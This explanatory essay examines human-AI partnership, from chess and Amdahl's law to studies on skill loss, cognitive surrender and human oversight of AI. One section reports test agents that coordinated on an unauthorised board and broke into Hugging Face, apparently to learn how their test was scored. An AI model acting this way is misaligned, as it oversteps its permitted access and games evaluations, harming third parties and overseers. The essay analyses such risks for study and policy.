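The rules of chess define winning, but the school governor has to decide what counts as a good outcome by weighing children's journeys against the school's costs. She may change her mind about how much each matters while writing to parents, and a faster search wouldn't settle that question. In Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity*, Kasparov says more broadly that any game covers only "a very limited area of human intelligence".

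Practice is also much easier to get in chess. An engine can play millions of games against itself, but nobody can repeatedly close a village school to find out what happens. Both chess players can see the whole board, while the governor doesn't know what the council will decide next year.

But hidden information may not protect people for long. In 2010 Kasparov contrasted chess with poker, where players can't see one another's cards and have to judge bluffs, but he noted that poker programs were already improving against strong players. Many jobs also include parts with a clear score, such as whether a program passes its tests or a trade makes money. Those parts could follow the course of chess even if the rest of the job does not.

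Without a clear score, it can also be hard to tell when the human no longer adds anything to a partnership. Freestyle chess players could compare their results with those of engines playing alone. If the governor's changes make an AI's letter slightly worse, she may go on believing that they improve it. Her council could make the opposite mistake and remove her while she is still catching problems that nobody measures.

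### The economic argument

In an essay, Gwern argues that competition will push people to let AI act for itself. The essay responds to Holden Karnofsky's proposal, first made in 2011, to build advanced AI as a tool. Like Google Maps, a "tool AI" would calculate the best option and show it to a person, who would decide whether to act. An "agent AI" would carry out the option itself. Gwern replies that people want to reach their destination without driving, rather than get good advice about a route.

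*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that AI companies are building agents because users want them and it makes business sense. But customers who want an agent to do the work for them may still want to choose the goal themselves.

Speed gives businesses a further reason to reduce human involvement. Gwern's example is high-frequency trading, in which software buys and sells within fractions of a second. If a human overseer accounts for half the time each decision takes, even infinitely fast software could only double the speed, a limit that a competitor without an overseer would not face.

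Gwern is applying Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about how much a process gains when only part of it becomes faster. Let *h* be the share of the original working time that people must still supply, and let AI do the rest *s* times faster. The whole job then speeds up by a factor of

S = 1 / (h + (1 − h)/s).

Suppose a full report on the school would take the governor 100 hours. AI can do 90 hours of the work 100 times faster, in 54 minutes, but she must do the other ten hours herself. The report then takes 10.9 hours, which is about 9.2 times faster. Even an AI that worked instantly could make the work only ten times faster.

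The governor's part now takes up 92 per cent of the time. If the AI became ten times faster again, the overall speed-up would rise only from 9.2 to 9.9. If she halved her own part to five hours by giving the other five to the AI she already has, it would rise to 16.8. She would therefore save much more time by reducing her share than by buying a faster AI. Gwern adds that an AI can replace a person despite being worse in many respects, if it is much faster or cheaper.

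Integrated partnerships are under the most pressure because the person takes part throughout. With a separate assistant, she mainly sets the task and checks the result. By Amdahl's law, the time taken by the human part limits how much faster AI can speed up the whole task, so looser coupling has an advantage even if people keep control of the goals. Supporters of brain-computer interfaces hope to speed up the human part instead, but an interface would reduce only the time people spend communicating.

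Speed isn't always worth pursuing, though. If the council will take six months to decide about the school, finishing the report in one hour instead of eleven makes little difference. One person can also oversee several jobs at once, which increases total output without making any single job faster. The report's accuracy may also depend on the ten hours the governor spends on it. Removing them would make sense only if the time saved mattered more than the extra mistakes.

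Gwern also argues that agents will become more intelligent than tools, because they can choose which data to examine and how long to think, and can learn from the results of their actions. The Go program AlphaGo reached about professional level by learning to predict the moves of human players, then became superhuman by playing against itself.

The essay supports this with a short proof. An agent can always do as well as a tool by choosing not to act, and it can do better whenever acting helps. But as Gwern acknowledges, the proof assumes that the agent has learned when not to act. The claim that a person can never make an AI worse relies on the same kind of assumption, that the person overrules the AI only when it is mistaken.

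Gwern concedes that regulation, unusual situations and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, but expects the economic pressure to remain. The essay also describes people who stay in the process but stop contributing much. The US Air Force struggled to find enough pilots to oversee its drones, and Gwern saw signs that operational pressure was turning those pilots into rubber stamps.

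### What people would still have to do

Even a very capable AI needs to know what people want. The commenter who proposed the $1,000 test thought human preferences and feedback would remain very valuable in an AI period, and was unsure whether that would still count as a cyborg period.

Whether close partnership lasts may depend on how people discover their preferences. If the governor can state what she wants in four lines, she can leave the rest to a separate assistant. But she may find out what matters to her only by reading a paragraph, disliking it and working out why, and then she needs to take part while the argument is still being developed. Licklider wanted computers to help people find the right question, and this reason for close partnership holds even if the computer is good at answering it. An AI might learn to predict her preferences from earlier sessions, but those records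 may be a poor guide to a choice she has never faced.

Responsibility is another reason to keep people involved. If the letter misleads parents, they will want someone to answer for it, and the governor can't satisfy them by blaming her software. The same applies to a doctor or an engineer who signs off work. But responsibility only requires someone to be answerable, and that person could approve the finished work without having taken part in it. Someone who has to sign 200 reports a day will have little time to do more than sign them.

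People also know things that nobody has written down. The governor may know that the bus can't get up the hill when it snows, or that two families will never share a car. She could put these facts in her instructions, but she is more likely to remember the hill when a draft mentions the bus, which favours working closely with the AI. An AI with access to years of her messages would need less of this help, though it still wouldn't know about a conversation she had at the school gate that morning.

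Some work is valuable because a person does it. Stafford points out in *Superhuman intelligence already exists* that more people play chess than ever, and that its human world championship has a larger audience, although engines play better than people. Online streaming and the television drama *The Queen's Gambit* probably account for part of this popularity, so other games may not do as well once machines master them.

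Chess suggests that this preference protects human work better than it protects partnership with AI. Audiences want to see what people can do by themselves, and Playchess normally uses software to catch players who secretly consult an engine. Freestyle tournaments, where players were meant to consult engines, almost disappeared while ordinary chess flourished. Similarly, a parent who wants to hear from the governor personally may think less of her letter if an AI helped her write it.

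Cardiff University's *Leave it to the Machines?* argues that people can have good reason to do things a machine could do for them. It also argues that as AI becomes more capable, people need more skill in deciding what to delegate and how. A person with that skill might choose a close partnership for work she cares about and hand over the rest, even if AI could do all of it faster.

### Signs from programming

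Kulveit and colleagues suggested in 2023 that programming was in a cyborg period. Since then, coding agents have taken over much of the work between a programmer's decisions. In Anthropic's data on Claude Code, the longest turns grew much longer in late 2025, and experienced users approved fewer actions by hand than new users, as one would expect from Gwern's argument.

But the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, and users in the *SWE-chat* study frequently pushed back. People were evidently still involved, though these figures don't show whether their involvement improved the results. To find out, researchers would have to let the agent finish some of the same jobs alone and compare that software with what it produced when people were involved.

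Some interruptions correct the agent's errors, and a better agent would need fewer of them. Others change the goal, as when a user sees a working program and realises that she wants something different. She might do that however good the agent was. Researchers could count the two kinds separately after each new model. If programming follows chess, corrections should become rare. Chess players never had to change the goal, so their history doesn't indicate how often programmers will keep doing so.

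## What each relation does to skill, judgement and authorship

A programmer who corrects a coding agent needs to know enough programming to notice its mistakes, and she may lose some of that knowledge if the agent does most of the work. Skill is one part of human agency, a person's capacity to form their own aims and judgements and act on them. AI might also affect whether people judge for themselves and whether they experience their thoughts and actions as their own.

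Skill, judgement and authorship can change independently. A taxi driver who has relied on satellite navigation for ten years may get lost without it, but she still decides which jobs to take. A man who could easily think through whether to move in with his girlfriend may let a chatbot decide for him. The school governor may feel that a letter is entirely hers even though her editor supplied its best argument.

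### The abacus and the calculator

In an essay for Nautilus, David Krakauer, the president of the Santa Fe Institute, divided objects that help people think into two kinds. He called the abacus a complementary artifact because people who practise with it enough can calculate without it, using a mental model of it. He called the mechanical calculator a competitive artifact because a person who loses it is no better at arithmetic than before she had it. He also counted slide rules and maps as complementary, and satellite navigation and machine learning as competitive.

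In an article for IEET, an institute that studies the ethics of technology, the philosopher John Danaher explains the difference in terms of what the user can see. A calculator can multiply 1,237 by 456, but it doesn't show the steps, so its user has nothing to reproduce in her head. Danaher also found Krakauer's definitions imprecise, partly because being no better off than before is different from being worse off. An adult who stops doing long multiplication may get worse at it, which could be detected by testing her before and after. But if a child always uses a calculator and never learns long multiplication, as may happen, only a comparison with other children would show what she had missed.

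How a person uses an aid matters too. A driver who studies the map on her navigation device before setting off may learn the route, although Krakauer lists the device as competitive.

Both integrated partners and separate assistants can fall on either side of Krakauer's distinction. An integrated partner can build a skill, as when a student argues with a chatbot until she can defend her position without it, or replace one, as when a programmer accepts so many suggested lines that she can no longer write her own. A separate assistant that returns a finished proof can teach a student who works through it, or let a student avoid learning how to prove anything. Some of Krakauer's own examples of complementary artifacts involve very close relationships. Citing the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins's work, he calls expert navigators' relationship with their instruments "near symbiotic".

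### Learning with and without AI

People who delegate a task don't practise it, so they probably lose the skill or never acquire it, though they might get better at giving instructions and checking results. Someone with an integrated partner keeps practising, but mostly on problems the AI has already made easier.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports an Anthropic experiment on 52 programmers. Each had to complete two short tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that helps a program do several jobs at once. None of them had used it before. Half, chosen at random, got a chat assistant based on GPT-4o that could see their code and write a complete, correct solution. Everyone could search the web and had up to 35 minutes. They then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

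The group with AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27, or about 0.74 standard deviations. That is roughly 15 per cent of the marks, although the paper reports 17 per cent. They finished slightly sooner on average, but the difference could easily be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors. People without AI ran into a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one for people with AI. Shen and Tamkin think that resolving those errors taught the group without AI how Trio works.

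The researchers also watched screen recordings of the AI group and described six ways of using the assistant, which cover 24 people:

| How they used the AI | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with a question or two, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
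| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 22 min | 65% |

By these figures, the 12 people in the last three rows averaged about 69 per cent. All 24 people in the AI group averaged about 51, which implies an average of roughly 66 for the people without AI. So about half the AI group seem to have learned as much as they would have without it. But they chose how to use the assistant, and they may have been keener or better programmers to begin with. The row with the highest score contains only two people.

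People who used the AI more did not learn more. Those who repeatedly asked it to fix or check their code made 5 to 15 requests each and got the lowest scores. The two people who scored highest began much like those who delegated everything, but then asked about the code they received. Typing out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it made no notable difference to scores.

Shen and Tamkin's experiment measured what people failed to learn in less than an hour, not whether they lost skills they already had. Participants were also told to work as fast as possible and were each paid $150, so they had little reason to study. Shen and Tamkin expect bigger losses with coding agents and code completion. Some participants reread the instructions and thought hard about how to word a question, which may have helped them learn. Coding agents and code completion don't require a question. If this is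 right, code completion could be worse for a beginner than a chatbot, even though it keeps her involved in every line.

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) reports a similar result with logic puzzles. People solved puzzles alone, then with AI help available, and then alone again. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who had asked did worse once it was gone. Weaker solvers may simply have asked for more help, though the first round measured each person's initial ability.

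To study longer periods, researchers have to rely on records of ordinary practice. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025, and looked for a pattern that it links to AI use in their practice records. Users who showed the pattern more strongly tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true of users linked to the teams for two elite programming contests. Among newer users who reached one of those contests, a larger shift towards the pattern was associated with better performance without AI. The paper suggests that qualifying for the contests selects people who add AI to their practice and excludes those who use it to avoid practising. This is plausible, but another possible explanation is that very able programmers improve under almost any method.

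*When the Scaffold Stays On* can use contests that ban AI to test unaided skill, but most jobs have no equivalent. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), experiments can measure what people learn only on a small scale, while usage data covers enormous numbers of people but doesn't show what they could do without AI. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning across society.

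### Following a wrong answer

People can keep a skill but stop using it. When a separate assistant returns a result, the user can decide whether to believe it, though she may not bother. An integrated partner may make a suggestion before she has formed a view, so she has no judgement of her own to compare it with.

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, as if it were one's own conclusion. They contrast this with cognitive offloading, in which a person hands over part of a problem but keeps reasoning about it, as an accountant does with a calculator.

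Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in all, used questions that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants answered seven such questions, and those with AI could consult a chatbot whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some questions and the tempting wrong answer to others, always with a short explanation.

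In the first experiment, the 121 people without a chatbot got 45.8 per cent of the questions right. The 238 people with one got 71.0 per cent right where it gave the right answer and 31.5 per cent right where it gave a wrong one. They consulted it on just over half the questions, and when they did, they followed 92.7 per cent of its right answers and 79.8 per cent of its wrong ones.

The figure of 79.8 per cent overstates how often the chatbot misled people, because many of them would have given the same wrong answer anyway. If the people who consulted it would otherwise have done as well as those who had no chatbot, about 54 of every 100 consultations in which it was wrong would have ended in a mistake regardless. The wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points across all questions, but people consulted the chatbot on 52.8 per cent of them, so it caused about 27 extra mistakes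 per 100 consultations. On this estimate, about a third of the people who followed a wrong answer would have been right without it.

Relying on the chatbot was not foolish, either. If it were right half the time, people with access to it would average about 51 per cent, compared with 46 per cent without it. On these figures, it would raise scores if it were right more than 36 per cent of the time, and a chatbot without hidden instructions to mislead would probably do far better. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a better system can be sensible.

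The finding about confidence is more troubling. People with the chatbot rated their confidence at 77 out of 100 on average, compared with 65 for those without it, and their ratings did not fall significantly when the chatbot gave them more wrong answers.

In the third experiment, the researchers paid some people 20 cents for each right answer, entered them in a $20 lottery, and told them after every question whether they had been right. These people rejected 42 per cent of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20 per cent for people without the payments and feedback, so people can evidently judge more carefully if they have a reason to. But they still got only 45.5 per cent of questions right when the chatbot was wrong, compared with 64.2 per cent when they had no chatbot. Because the researchers combined payment with feedback, the experiment can't show which of them helped.

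Shaw and Nave infer surrender mainly from the answers people gave. Some people who followed the chatbot may have stopped thinking, while others may have read its explanation carefully and found it convincing.

### Handing over personal decisions

Whether to leave a marriage depends partly on what the person values, so other people can't simply check the answer as they could with a puzzle. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from about a week in December 2025 for signs that AI was interfering with such decisions. They consider a person disempowered in a situation to the extent that her beliefs about it are false, her value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values.

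One example is a plan to clear a forest. An AI might convince someone that the forest is only degraded scrubland. It might press her to rank economic needs above the environment, even though those aren't her real priorities. Or if she is short of time and asks it to draft a public comment, the comment might misstate her position.

Conversations seldom reveal what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, using Claude itself to grade the conversations. Claude found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076 per cent of them, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for distorted value judgements or actions was rarer. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software development.

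The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations, they found signs that users had adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they found signs that users had acted against their own values. They found no cases of distorted value judgements, but people might well not notice if an AI had shifted their values.

These figures are rough. Claude's grades were within one level of a human's in over 95 per cent of test cases, but the scale has only four levels, so Claude could confuse mild cases with moderate ones and still meet that standard. The study covers one company's product, and some of the researchers work for that company. It also examines each conversation separately, so it would miss regret that a user expressed the following week or only to a friend.

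In a separate sample of more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. These interactions also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, though this may be partly because different people were leaving ratings. Ratings were well below average where users had acted against their values, often because the users regretted what they had done. But ratings were above average where users had adopted distorted beliefs, and most of those users still held the beliefs. Training a chatbot on such ratings could therefore increase the potential for disempowerment.

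### Whose words were they?

If the governor delegates a letter to a separate assistant, it is clear who wrote it, but she may feel that it doesn't represent her views. With an integrated partner, she might instead mistake the AI's ideas for her own.

Sharma and colleagues found some evidence about delegation in a group of about 50 cases, in which people sent romantic interests, former partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted or coached them to write. Many regretted it immediately and said things like "it wasn't me". But the messages had often damaged a relationship, which gave the senders a motive to disown them. Someone whose message was well received would have had less reason to question whether it was their own.

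Reports from close users suggest the opposite, since both janus and Flipnash described feeling no barrier between their own thoughts and a model's text. But these are only two people's accounts of their own experience. Shaw and Nave also suggest that people may come to believe an AI's reasoning is their own. People with a chatbot were more confident, which fits this suggestion, but a person can also be confident in an answer because she knows it came from a machine she trusts.

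Researchers could test the effect by having an editor suggest the point about buses to one group of governors as they write, and giving another group the same point in a finished draft. A week later, they could ask everyone which arguments they had come up with themselves and compare the answers with the logs. If the first group claimed the point as their own more often, close coupling would have changed their sense of authorship.

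Thinking of an idea first is only part of being its author. If the governor checks the bus timetable, decides that the editor's suggestion is right and can defend it at a parents' meeting, she can reasonably call the argument hers. She might think of a bad argument by herself and be unable to defend it when a parent objects. Authorship in this sense depends on whether she used her judgement, so she can still be the author when she and the editor are very closely coupled.

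### Writing and arithmetic changed people too

In Plato's *Phaedrus*, an Egyptian king objects to the invention of writing because he thinks people will stop exercising their memories. Few people today can recite an epic poem, but hardly anyone regrets learning to read. Defenders of AI can argue that it will similarly weaken some human skills and build others, and that testing what people can do unaided measures the skills they lose but not the ones they gain.

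Levinson (2023) treats culture as a collection of tools, some of which amplify the body, such as hammers, and others the mind, such as slide rules. He suggests that culture gives people "a whole new form of cognition" that is not wholly in the head. A calculator doesn't make its user better at multiplying, although, as Hutchins writes, it seems to amplify the user's abilities. Instead of multiplying, the user chooses the right calculation, presses keys and reads a display, which require different skills.

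Hutchins also writes about Micronesian navigators who see the night sky as a compass with 32 points and use it to describe courses between islands. Nobody would test their skill by blindfolding them, so unaided ability is not always the right standard. A programmer who will always have an AI might fairly ask why they should be quizzed without it.

Such examples show that losing an unaided skill can be worthwhile, but they don't show that every loss is. A calculator is reliable and does one narrow job, so an accountant can forget long multiplication and still decide what to multiply. A language model makes more mistakes, and it can also choose the calculation, interpret the result and write the recommendation. A person who hands over all these tasks may have no related skill left to specialise in.

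Sharma and colleagues don't consider someone disempowered if she can no longer navigate by the stars but has satellite navigation, because she can still get where she wants to go. They think a lost skill matters if a person needed it to see the world accurately, sense what she values or act on those values. By this standard, the governor could safely forget how to lay out a formal letter. But if she can no longer tell a good argument from a bad one, she can't choose sensibly between the AI's drafts.

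It also matters whether the user knows what she has lost. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, participants with access to AI reported learning less than those without it, and some said they had been lazy or still had gaps in their understanding. Knowing this, they could go back and study. Shaw and Nave's participants became more confident even though the chatbot was often wrong, so they had little reason to check.

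A choice that is harmless for one person may be harmful if everyone makes it. A programmer who never learns to find errors can rely on a colleague who did. But if none of the beginners in her company learn, the company will eventually have nobody who can find errors.

Krakauer worried that people would stop minding what they had lost. He compared recommendation software to the lotus in the *Odyssey*, which made sailors stop caring about going home. If someone no longer wants to judge for herself, her satisfaction is poor evidence that specialisation has served her well. The high ratings for conversations with Claude that risked disempowering people are evidence for this worry, though some of those users may have had good reasons to defer.

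### Is close coupling the cause?

The evidence suggests that the harm comes more from handing over judgement than from close coupling. Shaw and Nave's participants consulted a separate assistant and still followed most of its wrong answers. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, people who asked the AI for explanations learned much more than those who asked it for fixes, although the second group also had plenty of contact with it. Some people in Sharma and colleagues' study exchanged 50 to 100 or more messages with Claude in a single conversation while it scripted their romantic messages, down to the emojis and how many hours to wait. They mainly asked it what to say next, so they did little thinking of their own that it could take part in.

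None of these studies randomly assigned people to a close or a loose relation with AI, so closeness may still have an effect of its own. Closeness could make it easier to hand over judgement without noticing. The governor knows she has something to judge when a finished draft arrives, but when the editor completes her sentences, she makes a small decision every few seconds, and none seems important enough to stop for. But each of those decisions is also a chance to object, whereas with a finished draft, one lapse of attention is enough to let all nine hundred words through.

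In either relation, she could protect her judgement by writing down what she thinks before she consults the AI. She could then compare its suggestions with her own ideas, and she would know later which ideas she had started with. But she would give up some of the early help that Licklider wanted from a partner.

### Self++

*Self++* (Piumsomboon, 2026) proposes a way to design AI that strengthens people's abilities without replacing their judgement. The design is for extended reality, which includes virtual reality and glasses that add images to the user's surroundings. It draws on self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others. It also uses the free energy principle, which holds that the brain works to keep its predictions accurate, to explain why unpredictable technology can leave people confused or overloaded.

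Piumsomboon derives three requirements from these theories. The system must be transparent about its intentions, reasoning and uncertainty. It must adapt, so that help increases or fades as the user's needs and abilities change. And it must be negotiable, so that the user can refuse, challenge or reverse what it does.

Self++ applies these requirements to nine AI roles, ranging from close guidance to delegated work. As a tutor, the AI might show a trainee electrician arrows and ghostly hands over a real electrical panel. As an adviser, it might show an emergency doctor a decision tree, labelled to distinguish the AI's prognosis from the attending physician's opinion. As an "agentic worker", it might draft a queue of routes for an air traffic manager, flag the conflicts for people to handle, and let the manager reverse any clearance before it goes out.

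Several of these features address problems seen in the experiments. Help that fades gives the electrician the practice at working alone that people missed when they had the AI write all their Trio code. The doctor's labels record who thought what, which helps prevent mistakes about authorship. But labels are harder to apply when a person and an AI have developed an idea together, as the governor and the AI did with the argument about buses.

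The right to refuse is necessary, but it protects judgement less than it may seem to. Shaw and Nave's participants were free to reject the chatbot's answers but usually accepted them even when they were wrong. They accepted fewer wrong answers when they had money at stake and immediately found out whether they were right. A trainee electrician gets similar feedback, because the circuit either works or it doesn't. The governor gets no such feedback about whether her letter expresses what she believes.

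## Human oversight and the case for keeping AI a tool

The school governor is free to reject anything her editor suggests, but she may not know which suggestions she ought to reject. A colleague who reads the letter before she sends it might notice a false claim that she has come to accept. Oversight is the ability of a person or body to notice what a system does wrong and to correct or stop it. It requires a point at which someone can inspect the output, a reviewer whose judgement is independent of the system, enough time, and the power to stop the system. Integrated partners, separate assistants and delegated agents meet these requirements to different degrees:

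| | Integrated partner | Separate assistant | Delegated agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Point of inspection** | Each suggestion, but only briefly before it becomes part of the user's own argument | The finished result, before anyone uses it | The final report, when many of the agent's actions may already have taken effect |
| **Independent reviewer** | The user is a poor one, because the system helped to form her view | The user can be one if she thinks about the question before reading the answer | The user can be one, but may have only the agent's account of what it did |
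| **Enough time** | Seconds for each suggestion | As long as she likes, unless results pile up | Too little, if the agent acts faster than anyone can read |
| **Power to stop** | She can close the program, but she keeps any belief she got from it | She can discard the result | She has to notice the problem in time, and the controls have to work |

A separate assistant is the easiest to oversee, provided that the user reads the result. An integrated partner lets her object to each sentence, but she is less likely to notice a slow drift, because each sentence looks reasonable next to the one before.

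The overseer can be someone other than the user. A colleague who has never seen the editor's suggestions can inspect the finished letter and bring his own view of the matter. The governor can work with the editor as closely as she likes, because the colleague reviews what they produced together. A company can also make a delegated agent ask for approval before any step that is hard to undo, such as moving money. Someone can then inspect that step as she would an assistant's finished work, though a user who gets 200 such requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

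### What independence is worth

Suppose a bank's program recommends a decision on each of 1,000 loan applications, and 100 of its recommendations are wrong. A reviewer who judges the applications independently catches 80 of the mistakes. A second reviewer works through the applications with the program, which influences her view, and she catches 30. If neither rejects a correct recommendation, about 2 per cent of the recommendations the first reviewer accepts are wrong, compared with about 7 per cent for the second.

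These catch rates are invented, but a rate as low as 30 per cent is plausible, since the people who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot rejected only about a fifth of its wrong answers.

The example also assumes that both reviewers start with 100 mistakes, but someone who works closely with a program may prevent some of them by correcting it along the way. The second reviewer lets through 70 per cent of those that remain, so she would do as well as the first only if working closely with the program cut the 100 mistakes to 28 or fewer. The bank could instead have an independent colleague check everything she accepts. If he caught 80 per cent of the 70 mistakes she missed, 14 would get through. He would probably catch fewer, because the most obvious mistakes would already be gone.

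### Separate, but unsupervised

Keeping an AI system separate from people's thinking doesn't guarantee human oversight. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of a large group of agents that it had meant to isolate, and some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored.

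According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out. Nothing suggests that the agents had influenced the judgement of the staff responsible for them, and the company was able to contain them once it knew. Oversight failed because nobody noticed the attack in time. Reading 70,000 messages at ten seconds each would take one person about 194 hours, or nearly five working weeks.

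Software could pick out suspicious messages, but someone would then have to check that it picked the right ones. Closer coupling would not have been practical either, because nobody can work closely with 1,200 agents at once. The incident better supports limiting what agents can do unsupervised. But it happened in a hacking test, so it doesn't show how often agents doing office work would behave this way.

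### Four arguments for tools

Several writers want AI to remain a tool that people direct, but they have different dangers in mind.

Shneiderman, in *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his *Human-Centered AI*, objects to designing computers as teammates. Clifford Nass and his team at Stanford showed in psychological studies that people respond socially to computers that resemble people. Shneiderman thinks many designers wrongly conclude from this that computers should resemble people. Nass later wrote with Victoria Groom that robots "fail as teammates" because people expect them to fill a human role and react badly when they can't.

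Imitating people can also waste what a machine does well. One team designed a rescue robot that described its camera images to the operators in text messages, although they could have learned more in less time by looking at the images. Shneiderman prefers "tele-bots", his term for devices that people control but that may do a great deal automatically. NASA's Mars rovers, for example, can avoid obstacles by themselves, while dozens of operators on Earth control their systems.

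His other main concern is responsibility. He argues that a computer is never legally or morally responsible for anything, and that the word "teammate" can obscure this. The US Air Force began calling its drones "remotely piloted vehicles" instead of "unmanned autonomous vehicles", partly to make clear that the pilots were responsible.

These are good reasons not to give a machine a human personality, but they don't count against every integrated partner. The governor's editor has no name or face, and Shneiderman might call it a tool, even though it changes what the governor thinks. Bruni and colleagues, who build systems for people and machines to use together, call the debate over tools and teammates "quite sterile" because it ignores features of real systems. They propose thinking of the machine as a sidekick, but that may not help much, since a sidekick is also a person, and Shneiderman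 lists the word among the appealing images that might mislead users.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky criticised the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI, for neglecting the difference between tools and agents. For him, the difference lay in what a program does after it finds the best action. His tool AI would report that action, its likely results and some alternatives, and a person would decide what to do.

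The report lets the person inspect the plan and stop it, but it doesn't guarantee that she can judge it. A driver can compare a suggested route with a map, but a scientist who asks how to cure a disease might get a plan with 10,000 steps and have to rely on the program's summary. To write a good summary, the program would need information about which consequences she cares about. If it left one of them out, she could approve a plan that she would otherwise have rejected.

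In *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised March 2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre proposes that governments "close the gates" to AI that is smarter than people, autonomous and general in purpose. He worries most about the combination of these features. The proposal would not affect a chess engine, which plays chess far better than people but can do nothing else.

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre compares these limits to the ones governments have placed on nuclear weapons and human bioengineering. Without limits, he expects AI to win the race between companies and countries by replacing people in the economy and eventually controlling civilisation. He proposes holding AI's general ability at about the human level, which would still leave room for a very large industry. People could later decide to go further, after a worldwide discussion and with strong safety guarantees.

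In 2025, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, proposed a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world without acting on it, and without imitating or pleasing people. One part would propose theories to explain the data. Another would use those theories to answer questions, giving probabilities to show users how uncertain the answers were.

Bengio and his colleagues also want to use Scientist AI to restrain agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the chance of serious harm and allow the action only if that chance was below a set limit. If the limit were 1 per cent for each action, an agent could take 1,000 actions that each had a 0.5 per cent chance of causing harm, and about five would be expected to cause it. A safe limit would therefore have to be very low or apply to the whole job.

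Karnofsky, Aguirre and Bengio all want to limit what AI does without a person, rather than how closely it works with one. If the governor spent an afternoon thinking through explanations aloud with Scientist AI, it would be an integrated partner. Cyborgism also sought a very close partnership in which the model had no goals and only the human steered. So the case for tools is mainly a case against powerful delegated agents, and it isn't a reason to choose between an integrated partner and a separate assistant.

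### Can AI stay a tool?

A tool can become part of an agent without any change to the tool. Someone could write a short program that queries Scientist AI for an action that would probably achieve a goal, takes that action, feeds back the result, and repeats. Keeping AI a tool therefore also means controlling what people build around it. Gwern argues that competition gives people strong reasons to build agents.

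A legal ban would be difficult too. Officials would have to distinguish forbidden from permitted research, although autonomy and generality are matters of degree. They would also need intrusive inspections, and developers in other countries might continue anyway. Aguirre thinks his limits require less international cooperation than people might suppose. But if one major country refused to take part, the others would have to abandon the limits or fall behind.

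Another objection is that developers may already be training something unlike a tool. The alignment researcher David Dalrymple believes that a sufficiently capable model inevitably develops opinions of its own. If so, training it to present itself as a mere tool trains it to lie. If a system has learned to behave like a creature, with preferences that it acts on, calling it a tool doesn't remove those preferences and may make people less careful.

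The second part of this argument is stronger than the first. A company that rewards a model for pursuing goals over many steps has changed how the model behaves, whatever the company calls it. Whether models have opinions in any deeper sense is much less certain, and a model trained to claim opinions may describe itself no more accurately than one trained to deny them. A model's behaviour is better evidence than its description of itself, so researchers could give it many unrelated tasks and see whether it keeps favouring the same outcome without being asked to.

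Others defend the word "tool" because it helps people, especially children, set limits by reminding them that a chatbot isn't a friend, a parent or a therapist. This is sensible advice about using AI, and it is compatible with Dalrymple's advice about building it. For example, a developer can test a model for hidden preferences while a teacher tells her pupils to use it only for research.

### Regulation from inside the partnership

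All these proposals assume that a person can stand outside the AI and control it. Gutoreva and colleagues think this assumption fails once AI takes part in human thinking. The person and the AI can then go wrong together even if the AI follows every instruction, because it helped shape those instructions. They conclude that safety must come from "cognitive co-regulation", in which the person and the AI continually adjust and limit each other.

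Gutoreva and colleagues consider a rival view from older research on automation, that people can keep control if designers choose the right level of automation and users learn how far to trust it. They reply that this fails if the machine changes the strategies people would use to supervise it. They add that AI agents carry out long tasks and can disrupt supervision before anyone can restore it.

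The first reply applies well to the governor, who may judge her editor's suggestions by standards she picked up from the editor. The second gives less support to co-regulation. An agent working alone overnight can do little to influence anyone's thinking, so it calls for better monitoring and earlier stopping points. Gutoreva and colleagues concede that claims based mainly on conversations with language models may not apply to agents that work for long periods.

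Some advocates of human oversight want AI systems to justify their proposals, show how uncertain those proposals are, reveal their sources where possible and make it easy to compare several sources. When the stakes are high, the system should prompt the user to verify the answer. People would continue to set goals and make value judgements, while AI would find patterns, combine information and explore what might have happened otherwise.

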